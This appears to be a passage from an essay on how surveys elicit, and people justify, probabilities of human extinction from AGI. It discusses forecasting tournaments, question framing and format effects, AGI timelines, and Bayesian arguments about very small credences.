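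This could be consistent, because researchers who expect AGI within a few decades, and think the danger will come soon after it, should give nearly the same figure for a century as for all time. Or respondents may have given the first number that seemed right for "AI kills us all" and paid little attention to the date. Asking a group about the next five years would help distinguish these explanations. They should give a much lower figure if they are thinking about arrival dates, and something like 5% again if they are not.

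A participant in the XPT recalled that some forecasters gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right on any view of AI. This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how common the mistake was, but the people who made it had volunteered for months of forecasting. Asking for several dates side by side makes such errors easy to catch.

### What shorter timelines change

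Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, a newer question about AGI. The definition requires a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts give a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

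The dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so for a fifty-year estimate their probabilities have to be multiplied by 80%, the chance that it does. This gives a chance of arrival of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line from 60% in 2065 to 80% in 2100 puts the chance by 2076 at about 66%. Multiplying medians is crude, but the result is good enough to show how much the arrival date can matter.

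Even these dates may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's first resolved questions and found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports the same pattern for the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters and the public underestimating progress the most.

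Several forecasts since the LEAP survey are much earlier. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This milestone is narrower than AGI, though it could bring AGI closer.

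Survey estimates of when AGI will arrive also depend on how the question defines it and how the question is worded. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. The first date is within the next fifty years and the second is long after them. For the question about tasks, respondents who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave dates about 17 years away, while the date was about 34 years away for those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Someone who uses a published timeline in a fifty-year estimate should check which question the respondents were asked.

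An earlier arrival most directly raises the chance that AGI comes within the period, which cannot exceed 100%. A person who starts from 66% and becomes certain that AGI will arrive by 2076 should multiply her extinction estimate by about 1.5. If she started from the 13% that superforecasters gave for 2070 in the survey after the XPT, she should multiply it by almost eight. In the earlier table, Marta's estimate would double to 0.2%, while Nadia's would rise fiftyfold to 5%. So news about timelines should hardly change near-zero estimates that rest on a belief that AGI is safe, but it should greatly change those that rely on a late arrival.

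If AGI arrives early, more of the risk from slow dangers also falls within the fifty years. In the example with a 0.5% risk spread over a hundred years, the fifty-year estimate was 0.09%. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2028, 48 of those hundred years would fall before 2076, and the estimate would be 0.24%.

The risk AGI would pose may also depend on when it arrives. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research would lower this by about one percentage point a year. On that assumption, the risk would be 44% if it arrived in 2028 and 22% if it arrived in 2050. The risk would not fall to 1 in 1,000, the level at which he would consider the problem solved, until around 2072. He calls the numbers very uncertain, and they cover all existential catastrophes, not only extinction.

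The effect of delay is less clear than the straight line suggests. McAleese expects safety research to become more useful as AGI approaches, because researchers can then work on systems more like AGI, so a decade far from AGI might lower the risk less than the decade just before it. He also notes that AI could become more dangerous because of war, or because a stock of powerful hardware lets a new system improve suddenly. A longer wait allows more time for both.

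If AGI arrives in 2028 and nothing terrible has happened by 2045, people will have to re-estimate the risk for the years left until 2076. Someone who had expected the danger to pass within ten years of arrival could cut her estimate to almost zero. But someone who had expected it to be spread over a century would still expect most of it to lie ahead, and 17 safe years would be only weak evidence that she was wrong.

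## Does the way the question is asked produce the number?

Changing the end date can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more, but changing how the question is asked can change it far more. When FRI asked the same members of the public again on a different form, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

### One group of people, two sets of answers

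To compare the XPT's forecasters with ordinary people, FRI asked 912 college graduates on the online platform Prolific for percentages. Their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he at first wondered whether FRI had learned anything by asking the specialists.

FRI then went back to the same group and showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

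| Extinction by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X", after the examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two rows are easy to mix up. The 5% is for all causes and the 1 in 30 million is for AI, so their ratio of 1.5 million compares estimates of different events.

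A factor of 600,000 is larger than most of the disagreement among the XPT's forecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the 95th and 5th percentiles of their nonzero answers, expressed as yearly risks. The 95th percentile is between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th, depending on the category of risk.

However, AI's share of the total risk hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second. The median answers to the two questions can come from different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that respondents had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea of the absolute level.

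The figure for all causes in the second set of answers looks far too low, so those answers don't reliably correct the first set. At a constant yearly rate, a chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 implies that humanity can expect to last more than a billion years, about a thousand times as long as a typical mammal species. Few respondents can have meant that. The 5% may well have been too high, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

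### What changed the answers?

FRI changed several things at once. Respondents wrote "1 in X" instead of a percentage, had just read a list of examples, some very rare, and were answering for the second time. Being asked again may suggest to people that their first answer was wrong, especially if the new question comes with a list of tiny probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that the examples mattered. Both new medians were close to the chance of a newborn becoming president, as if many people had looked for an extremely unlikely event and then gone a little lower. In later work, FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their number depends on where FRI's list ends.

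Some readers of the XPT report suspected that asking for percentages inflated the estimates. People mostly see percentages in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts, and "1 in N" odds in discussions of lotteries. Someone who thinks AI could conceivably kill everyone but almost certainly won't might therefore answer 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI. Asked whether the chance of extinction was zero, she answered, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

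Others thought a list of rare events would affect people more than the format would. One of them proposed an experiment. One group would see FRI's examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would answer in "1 in X" after seeing commonplace examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible, and if only the second did, the format would be. Using new respondents for each version would also remove the effect of asking twice. Nobody appears to have published results from such an experiment.

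### Would experts change their answers too?

An FRI employee, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee said this particular effect had received little attention, although *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a March 2022 proposal by Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, has a section on choosing tools for eliciting probabilities. The employee expected the effect to be weaker in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities.

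The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, so a percentage format did not stop them from writing very small numbers. But they earned their reputation on a different kind of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts and needed questions that resolve quickly, and that it never aimed to estimate the chance of extreme events. A forecaster can be excellent at distinguishing 20% from 30% without any practice at distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

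A weaker effect could still be large. A critic of the employee's argument imagined that the new form of the question lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The superforecasters' median for 2100 would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the AI experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Both estimates would be close to zero, and the experts would be less worried than the superforecasters. These reductions are hypothetical, but the published data can't rule them out.

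Grace and colleagues considered whether the AI researchers they surveyed might show a similar effect, and thought their quantitative training might protect them. They also noted that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and inferred that examples of other risks were unlikely to lower the answers radically. This is not very reassuring, because someone can think about AI for years without having to judge whether an event's probability is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

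In September 2024, Karger said that FRI had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. As of December 2026, it seems that no one has published a test on either group. We therefore don't know how much of the gap between a 5% estimate and a near-zero one would remain if everyone used the same well-designed form.

### What the response scale allows

A scale of whole percentages can push small estimates up as well as down. Suppose 100 people all think the chance of extinction is 0.01%. Ninety round it to 0%, and the other ten enter 1% because they refuse to call extinction impossible. The median is then zero, and the mean is 0.1%, ten times what they all believe.

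Marking a point on a line avoids rounding but creates other problems. For *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked medical experts to mark probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a horizontal line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts were uncomfortable because the line gave them so little to go by. When they put several marks on one line, they also seemed to space them neatly. On a ten-centimetre line, Marta's 1 in 1,000 would be a tenth of a millimetre from the end, and few people trying to space their answers neatly would put a mark there.

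The researchers also asked the experts to imagine 100 patients and say how many would have a given characteristic. This may be easier to picture, but the smallest answer above zero is 1 in 100. A respondent would have to imagine at least 10 million people to give Joel's answer as a whole number.

Some questions require the answers to add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to assume that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with between 14% and 19% for questions about extinction or disempowerment alone in the same survey. The 9% should be the higher figure, because it covers other terrible outcomes too and assumes that the technology exists. Having to leave room for good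 outcomes may have kept the bad ones down. The format could also inflate unlikely outcomes, since respondents might give every option a few points just because it is on the list.

Round numbers can also exaggerate a small difference between groups. Few people answer 7%, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. If 51 of 101 people answer 5% and the other 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if one person switches from 5% to 10%. Below 1%, the natural round numbers are 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. Rounding to the nearest of these, measured by ratio, can change an estimate by a factor of up to about three.

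Verbal answers lose even more information when the chance is low. In some of the questions from Grace and colleagues, "unlikely" meant a chance of 10% to 40%, which leaves "very unlikely" for everything below 10%. Marta, Joel and someone who thought the chance was 9% would all have to choose "very unlikely". The "not at all likely" option in the Rethink Priorities poll has the same problem, and it has no numerical upper limit.

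A survey can also suggest a danger that respondents would not have thought of. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked people to name in their own words the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch ones mentioned AI. The others did not necessarily think AI was harmless, since they could name only three causes and may not have had it in mind. But asking everyone for the probability of extinction from AI will also produce numbers from people who had never considered the question.

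### Small changes of wording

Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for disaster from any AI advances but 10% for disaster from loss of control alone. Their 2022 survey had already produced this odd pair of medians, with 149 and 162 respondents, so chance is not a very convincing explanation.

However, the effect is smaller than it looks. The means in 2023 were 16.2% and 19.4%, a difference of about a fifth, and the median may have doubled partly because respondents prefer to answer 5% or 10%. Some respondents may also have read the question about control as asking what would happen if humans were unable to control AI, which would justify a higher answer.

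Another possibility is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a less detailed event that includes it. "Humans lose control of AI and die out" explains how the disaster happens, so it may seem more believable than "AI causes extinction". Psychologists have studied this mistake for decades. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) surveyed 4,080 articles and counted 272 experiments on probability estimates, 37 of them with well-reported data, but found almost no data for events with a probability below 10%. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a vivid scenario would raise an estimate of 1 in 10,000 by a fifth or a hundredfold.

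Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers to later ones. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers expected machines to master every occupation more than sixty years after mastering every task. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated when machines could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that working through specific cases may have changed the answers. These occupations might have influenced respondents in a similar way to FRI's lightning strikes.

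One of the first surveys of FRI's expert panel, LEAP, had a wording problem in 2025. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists, voting at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

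The difference matters most for people with very low estimates. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 1 in 1,000 chance, but expects 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" even if progress is slow. Her correct answer to FRI's question is then about 5%, fifty times her own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. FRI asked about a vote because it wanted a question with a definite result that it could later score. After the criticism, it corrected the text to describe the forecast as a share of panellists. By then it was too late to find out how everyone had understood the question, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

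The same critic objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress, leaving no suitable option for someone who expected less. FRI's researchers replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too. That reading is reasonable, but respondents may still take the slowest option as a hint about what informed people consider slow. The problem applies to estimates of how likely each scenario is, not to LEAP's 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, which take a scenario as given.

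### How people judge and use rare probabilities

Some events have known frequencies, so psychologists can check people's judgements of them. In a classic experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants estimated how many people die each year from causes that range from very common to very rare. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyses eleven sets of such judgements, covering up to 41 causes, and finds that people greatly compress the differences. It fits the formula

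judged frequency ≈ c × (true frequency)^b

where c is a constant. If b were 1, people would get the ratios right. The median value was 0.48, and the values ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. With b at 0.48, a cause of death that is 10,000 times as common as another seems only about 80 times as common.

Marta's and Joel's credences also differ by a factor of 10,000. If people compressed their own credences in the same way, a survey would show the two of them much closer together than they are. But recalling how many people die of a disease differs from reporting a belief, and according to the study, the error may be smaller when people report their own beliefs. The experiments show that people without reference points tend to misjudge large ratios, but they don't provide a formula for correcting someone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

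When people have to act, they often make the opposite mistake. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, describes how people mostly ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked to consider them. Experience can encourage people to ignore a risk. If one card in a hundred loses, a person who draws twenty times, returning the card each time, has an 82% chance of never seeing a losing card. She may then play as if there were none. If someone instead tells her about the losing card and asks how worried she is, she may give it too much weight.

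A person could therefore say "basically zero" in conversation and write 2% on a questionnaire without having changed her mind about AI. She may be treating a small chance as zero when she talks, and the questionnaire item itself may make the danger seem bigger, so neither answer is automatically the better one.

### Better ways to ask

Comparing a risk with known ones is one of the more promising methods. Morris suggests asking whether a disaster is more or less likely than being struck by lightning, for example, so that respondents don't have to produce a number from nothing. Karger demonstrated something similar in his interview. Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and he put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Reference points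 therefore don't always lower estimates, but this was one person answering one question, and Karger stressed that nobody knows whether such examples help on average.

The list should continue well past the answer people are likely to give, so that they don't just choose the last item. Researchers could also show different lists to different groups. If the group shown rarer examples gives much lower estimates, the list is partly determining the number.

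In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent proposed asking for the order of magnitude first. Respondents would choose a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He thought people were more likely to say 0.001% when they meant 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything as unlikely as the second figure. Working down through the ranges would at least make them consider chances that small.

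A logarithmic scale does much the same on a line by giving equal space to each factor of ten, so Marta and Joel would no longer make their marks in almost the same place. Zero can't appear on the scale, so it needs a separate box for "impossible". The scale also has its own bias. Someone who has no idea and marks the middle will record about 1 in 300,000 on a logarithmic line from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion, but 50% on a line from 0% to 100%.

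Another option is to fix the probability and ask for the date. Forecasting tournaments have commonly done the reverse for continuous quantities, dividing the possible values into ranges and asking for the probability of each, as Zhu, Petrov and colleagues note in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024). Although extinction either happens or doesn't, a survey could ask by what year its chance would reach 1 in 1,000. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, fixing the probability gave earlier dates than fixing the year, and they don't know which version is closer to the truth.

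Researchers can test these methods on events with known frequencies. Atanasov was leading such an experiment for FRI in 2024, and Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. They had data from only a few hundred people then, and he wasn't sure the result would hold up. He also suggested working up gradually from the chance that lightning kills a random person this year, which can be estimated well from past records, to the same chance fifty years from now, which depends partly on unknown technology. That would show whether a method still works as the records become less relevant, although forecasting extinction from AGI would be a further step.

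An interviewer can check whether someone's estimates are consistent without knowing the right answer. In Pinsent's example, someone puts the risk from all biological causes at 1% and the risk from natural pandemics at 0.8%. The interviewer could point out that natural pandemics would then account for 80% of the biological risk, and let her change either number. Vasco Grilo suggested asking about a series of increasingly large population losses. He suspects that many forecasters who estimate "extinction" are picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. FRI's threshold of 5,000 survivors requires a loss of about 99.99994%. Grilo expects the series to lower people's estimates. This may be partly justified, because the questions make people notice the survivors. But people might also lower their estimates only because they feel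 that each step should reduce the number noticeably.

The most direct remedy for the problem FRI uncovered is to ask in two formats and have the respondent reconcile her answers. Suppose she writes 1% on a percentage form and then chooses 1 in 1 million from a list. The interviewer can tell her that the first is roughly the chance of seven heads in a row and the second the chance of guessing a six-digit code, then ask which is closer to what she believes and why. An analyst who averaged the two without asking would get about 0.5% with the arithmetic mean and 1 in 10,000 with the geometric mean, so the choice of formula would decide whether her estimate counted as near zero. If she can't choose between her answers, the analyst should report both.

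## How small a credence can a person justify?

A good questionnaire lets people answer one in a billion, or exactly zero, but they still need grounds for such a number. Zero is the hardest answer to defend, because no evidence could change it.

### Exactly zero

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence. In the form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person with credence P(H) in a hypothesis H who learns evidence E should move to

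P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. If P(H) is zero, the result is zero, whatever the evidence. Suppose an AI system kills half of humanity in a week, and Joel considers this ten million times as likely if AGI goes on to kill everyone as if it doesn't. His credence in extinction should rise from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 2. Someone who started at exactly zero would stay there.

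Under Cromwell's rule, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* puts it, people should give a probability of 0 only to what logic shows to be false, and 1 only to what logic shows to be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Extinction from AGI involves no contradiction, so the rule excludes a credence of zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* adds that nobody can reach zero from a positive starting point without infinitely strong evidence. A person who reports zero must therefore have started there or rounded down, because learning about AI couldn't have taken her to exactly zero.

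Some positive credences are almost as bad as zero. Pruss (2021) argues that nobody should start with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the theory of relativity, because people can make only a limited number of observations and might never collect enough evidence to confirm it. Raising that credence to 50% would take fifty independent pieces of evidence, each a hundred times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false.

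Philosophers disagree about whether every possibility deserves a positive credence, a requirement they call regularity. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, argues against regularity. A dart thrown at random at a line could land on any of infinitely many equally likely points, so each point has probability zero. Defenders of regularity reply that each point should get an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hájek answers that some points would still get a credence of zero if the line contained enough of them. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, adds that some accounts of conditional probability allow a credence of zero to rise when a person learns something else that also had a credence of zero.

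This debate offers little support to anyone who reports a zero chance of extinction from AGI. Pruss (2021) points out in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that the most discussed cases don't come up in scientific practice. Extinction could happen in a great many ways, so it isn't a single point among infinitely many. The evidence for it would consist of events such as mass deaths, to which everyone gives some positive credence, so Easwaran's solution doesn't apply. An interviewer can ask a person who answers zero what would change her mind, and if anything would, her credence is above zero.

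### The chance that the argument is wrong

Most people with tiny estimates have an argument for them. Suppose Joel adopts Thorstad's six-step chain and treats its product, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ or about 1 in 4.5 million, as his estimate for extinction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

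P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Say Joel sees a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 1% if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.00000022 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

His estimate is now 1 in 10,000, about 450 times the chain's result, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the chain had produced one in a trillion, his estimate would hardly change. The table shows the results for other inputs.

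| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1 million | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

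An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

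Thorstad's chain has only six numbers to multiply, so a slip in the calculation is unlikely. Its model is more likely to be wrong, because it covers only one route to disaster and depends on correctly judging how the steps are connected. No established theory predicts AGI's behavior the way Newton's laws predict an asteroid's path, either. For an argument like this, a 10% chance of a serious flaw seems at least as reasonable as 1%.

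Joel should not, however, count the same doubt twice. If he chose 0.1% for alignment difficulty after allowing for the chance that he has misunderstood the problem, that doubt is already in the product. The correction should cover only what he hasn't allowed for, such as missing routes to extinction or links between the steps.

Physicists faced the same problem when they assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The analysis did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. It had ignored the fact that only survivors can look back on a safe record.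 Their corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is real. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster, and objects that an error in such an estimate is far more likely than the disaster itself.

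A second, independent argument for safety can justify a much smaller credence. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk would be 1% in that case, this possibility adds one in a million to the total. Mangano and Steven Giddings used three overlapping arguments to show that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Combining Thorstad's chain with the low extinction rate of mammals would not give Joel two independent arguments, because both would fail if AGI turned out to be a new and more capable competitor.

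### Objections to the correction

The result depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, which may itself be tiny. In the table's second column, where that risk is one in a million, the correction makes almost no difference. Ord and colleagues concede that this risk is the hardest number to estimate. Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests using what you would have believed without the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and the model is broken, that might be 50%.

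Without the chain, Joel might rely on the mammal rate, which gives about 1 in 20,000 over fifty years. Allowing a 1% chance that the chain is flawed then raises his estimate only to 1 in 1.4 million, about three times the chain's result. People who start from very different estimates can therefore apply the formula and still disagree. But the formula does limit how much one argument can lower an estimate. If Marta trusts an argument at 99%, it can lower her estimate by at most a factor of a hundred, so if she would have said 1% without it, she can't go below 1 in 10,000 with it.

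Another objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but an estimate of 1 in 4.5 million can rise much further than it can fall. Even if the true figure were zero, correcting the error would lower the estimate by only about 0.00002 percentage points.

Critics also worry that the same reasoning would inflate every far-fetched danger, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. That is a good reason to ignore the risk when deciding whether to drop a pencil, but it doesn't tell us how small the credence should be.

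Thorstad goes further in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone can invent countless such futures, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all come true. So he thinks anyone who gives a strong claim about the future even a 1% chance must argue for it. He applies this mainly to the hypothesis that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall and stay extremely low, but also to the claim that AI poses a significant near-term risk.

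Thorstad is right that being unable to rule something out doesn't make it 1% likely. But Joel can't give extinction from AGI a tiny probability just because it belongs to a large family of strange futures. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that treating one's own starting point as the default unfairly favors one's own view. Unlike the time of carols, extinction from AGI also has a proposed mechanism, and many informed people take it seriously.

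From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against assigning frightening but unprecedented events a probability of at least 1% by default. In large systems, probabilities often end up very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance of 20 heads in a row is below one in a million. This is a fair objection to an automatic minimum, and Ord and colleagues' formula doesn't impose one. But coin tosses have a known probability and don't influence one another. Sceptics and those worried about AI disagree about whether the obstacles to an AI catastrophe share these properties.

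A low estimate from multiplying the probabilities of several steps is not in itself a sign of error. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, grants that this method may bias the answer downwards, but leans towards the view that an AI disaster does need several things to happen.

### When is a tiny credence earned?

A person can justify a very small credence. For example, Bob has a one in a billion chance of winning a fair lottery with a billion players. Doubts about whether the lottery is fair don't raise that figure, because someone who rigged it would be no more likely to favor Bob than any other player.

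Three things can support a credence this small. The first is a known mechanism, as in the lottery. The second is a long record. On his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines 5,000 great theorems that have each stood for an average of 200 years, with none overturned, which adds up to a million theorem-years. He takes this as good evidence that the chance of a given theorem being disproved next year is below one in a million. The third is a very specific claim, which covers only a tiny share of the possibilities. A credence of one in a billion could be reasonable for "AGI will kill everyone in March 2041 with a virus made in Lisbon".

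Extinction from AGI meets these conditions poorly. Nobody has a model of advanced AI that lets them calculate the risk, as one can for a lottery, and there is no record of past AGIs. The claim is partly specific because it requires all or nearly all humans to die within fifty years, which is a good reason to give it a much lower probability than a smaller disaster. But it doesn't specify how they die, and the probabilities of many unlikely scenarios can add up. A thousand separate scenarios with a probability of one in a million each give a total of 1 in 1,000.

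Adding up scenarios can also make the total too high. A reader of From the New World, who thinks the risk from AI is low but above zero, wondered whether he had good arguments for each scenario or was just reluctant to write zero. If he gave 1 in 1,000 to each of a thousand separate scenarios because anything less felt overconfident, his total would be 100%.

Most people are also bad at judging when extreme confidence is justified. In the trivia experiments that Alexander describes, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. These were true-or-false questions, so the error rates don't carry over directly to lotteries or extinction, but they are a reason for caution when someone feels that the odds against something are a million to one.

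Alexander also points out that a person who uses one in a million properly should be able to make a million equally confident predictions and be wrong about once. At 25 to a page, those predictions would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. He was answering a commenter who, around 2015, had put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert now gives an 80% chance that a demanding version of human-level AI will arrive before 2100. The commenter was discussing AI's arrival, not extinction, but many sceptics about extinction also have to make confident predictions about the limits of a new technology.

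### How much should other people's opinions count?

Joel knows that many well-informed people give figures of 10% or more. Suppose he decides there is a 5% chance that their estimate is the right one to use, and keeps 95% for his own 1 in 10 million. His credence should then be

5% × 10% + 95% × 0.00001% ≈ 0.5%

or 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times his original figure. Even a 1% weight would bring him to 1 in 1,000. A weight of one in a million would double his estimate. The effect in the other direction is tiny, since a worried person who gives Joel's view a 5% weight only moves from 10% to 9.5%. A weighted geometric mean would leave Joel at about 1 in 5 million, but as with Bates's simulated worlds, his credence should be the ordinary mean.

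The case for moving at least a little is that people misjudge arguments, even ones they have studied closely. A commenter on Yetter-Chappell's *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argued that someone can still disagree with an expert after questioning them, yet move towards the expert's view. Alexander gives an example of what happens when people don't. In a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers, some 80 were at least 99.9% sure that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that they don't. Whichever group is right, at least 80 of these 250 people were wrong despite giving themselves at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

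Others in the discussion of Yetter-Chappell's post refused to defer. One called deference an appeal to authority and wanted to judge the arguments themselves. Another pointed out that many intelligent people believe in alien visitors, and that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in the imminent arrival of AGI. On this view, deference makes sense in fields with reliable methods, such as climate science, but AGI forecasting lacks them. Someone replied that supernatural claims conflict with known physics, while AGI doesn't. This exchange was about when AGI will arrive, but the same arguments apply to extinction.

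The number of worried people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some people are more likely than others to answer the surveys. Sempere is uneasy about the social pressure in his own circle, which could keep estimates high without new evidence. Sceptics may face just as much pressure from their own circles against giving high estimates.

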